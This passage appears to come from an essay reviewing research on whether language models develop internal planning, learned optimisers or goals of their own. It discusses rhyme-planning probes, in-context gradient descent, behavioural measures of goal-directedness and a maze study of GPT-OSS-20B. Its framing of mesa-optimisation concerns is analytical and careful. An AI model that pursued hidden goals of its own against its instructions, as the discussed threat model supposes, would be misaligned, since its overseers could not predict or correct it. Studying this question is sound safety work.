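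This kind of planning helps immediately, because knowing the noun lowers the loss on the next token, but a rhyme doesn't appear until the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen describe a 2025 study in which Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's next line ended in "rabbit", and a "rabbit" feature was already active before the model wrote that line. Altering such features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

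Qwen-3 models did much less of this. On 985 opening lines, the 14-billion-parameter model found a rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models produced a different rhyme in about 40% of cases when Hanna and Ameisen steered them towards it. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward.

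*Where's the Plan?* (2026) offers a likely reason. All the Qwen3 models up to 32 billion parameters and all the Llama-3 models up to 70 billion kept relying on the last word of the first line while writing the second. Information about the rhyme was also present at the line break, but the models didn't use the information there. They could reread the last word of the first line when they needed the rhyme, so they didn't have to decide in advance.

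Foresight is also short when models reason in writing. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal values during a chain of thought. For the next two steps, the right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time. Longer foresight occurred only on tasks with a regular structure, such as parity. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), the signal also faded quickly with distance.

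Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan task by task, where planning lowers the loss enough to be worth the capacity it uses. This agrees with the first premise and suggests that the second is false for short plans. The Qwen-3 models were also instruction-tuned, so the results don't reflect next-token training alone.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A different kind of learned optimiser may work on examples in the prompt. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and others argued that transformers can learn from these examples by a process equivalent to gradient descent.

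Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then a new x, and the model has to predict the matching y. Fitting the rule y = w·x by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w = 0, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ after one step. The prediction is then

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

An attention layer without the usual softmax can compute this sum directly. It adds up the earlier yᵢ, weighting each by how well its xᵢ matches the new x.

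With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, one step gives w = 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. A second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 4.5, closer to the correct 6. A model with more layers can take more steps, and each step lowers the loss, so gradient descent can find this optimiser gradually.

It's debatable whether this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the squared error doesn't have to appear in the model as a separate quantity. Even if it does, the objective is to fit the examples in the prompt, which is very different from a goal about the outside world. Jenner and colleagues also point out that work of this kind uses models trained specially for simple problems.

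### Do worked plans and reinforcement learning supply the steps?

The path-star results support part of this reply. Models that couldn't learn the task learned it easily when the path was written backwards. A model can also learn a procedure from written steps and come to carry it out in a single forward pass, as in the parity experiments of Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, but nobody has shown this for a general planner.

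An internal planner is also less necessary when a model can write out its reasoning. The model can list options in its chain of thought, compare them and revise. The search then takes place in the text, where people can read it, and each forward pass only has to produce the next step. The argument from hardness doesn't apply to this kind of planning, because each step is useful by itself and people have written many examples.

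Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning may increase the pressure on a model to plan internally. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" and continues from there. When a model trains on its own outputs, it has to continue from its mistake. But as with worked solutions to parity, reinforcement learning can only strengthen plans that the model already produces at least occasionally.

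*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists questions on which the institute knows of no prior work. One is how to detect and control the emergence of internal optimisers during training.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Looking inside a model is difficult, so some researchers measure goal-directedness from behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turn Dennett's intentional stance into a formula. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

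Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predictive model chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's value and β is how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives the correct 80%. The score is the average log-probability of the mouse's choices under this model, minus that under random choice:

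0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal. The measure also can't distinguish goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation tested. In mazes where all doors are red and nothing else is, an agent gets the same score for seeking doors as for seeking red objects.

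A system's goal-directedness score also depends on which outcome is chosen as the goal. Any system that acts deterministically gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't influence, so a predictor in pretraining would score zero for every goal about what the coming text contains.

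Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate motivation from ability. They compare a model's result R with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

(R − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of block heights. Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and the model measures single blocks accurately enough that its towers could average 17 cm. If they actually average 16.5 cm, the model scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

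Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Encouragement in the prompt helped only a little.

A low score can have several causes, such as training that didn't show the model how to combine the subtasks or that favoured short answers. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model could score 1 because following instructions is its only goal, or because following them serves some other goal.

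### Computing ahead, representing a goal and having one

Discussions of planning often treat three claims as one: that a model computes ahead, that it represents some agent's goal, and that it has a goal of its own that steers its outputs across contexts. Any of these can be true without the others.

To show that a model computes ahead, we need to find an internal representation of a later step and show that changing it alters what the model does now. Researchers have done this for the chess network Leela and, over short distances, for language models.

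A network that looks ahead doesn't always output the move it finds. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network computed the correct move in a middle layer but output a different one. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but later layers favoured safer moves. Steering the network against this bias recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The bias influenced the output more than look-ahead did, although nothing suggests that the network searches for safe positions.

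A model may represent an agent's goal because it needs to predict that agent. For example, a good predictor of detective stories has to keep track of the murderer's goal. To test for this, we would look for an internal variable that tracks that goal across different wordings of the story, then change the variable and check that the murderer's predicted actions change while the detective's don't. A positive result would show that the model represents the murderer's goal, but not whether the model has goals of its own.

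Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, as it moved through grid mazes towards a goal square. Their probes could roughly locate the agent and the goal, and predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been the best moves on the map that the probes recovered, so many of them may reflect an imprecise map rather than a weak goal. But patching a single layer at the probed positions didn't change the model's moves, so it's unclear whether the model used the information at those positions.

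To show that a model has a goal of its own, we would need to find one aim that predicts its choices across different prompts, characters and tasks, including cases where that aim conflicts with the instructions. We would also want to find a change to the model's internals that shifts the aim in all those settings at once. None of the experiments above shows this. In the mazes, the prompt set the goal square, and a different prompt would have given the model a different goal.

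The closest thing the model had to an aim of its own was an attraction to keys. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Calling the object a stone instead would test this. If the attraction disappeared, an association with the word would explain it better than a goal would.

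The argument from hardness is mainly about search, so it has little bearing on whether a model can have a goal in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it's unclear whether search is necessary for them. Many small behaviors that each lower the loss could together push a model's outputs in one direction, and the model could learn them one at a time through gradient descent.
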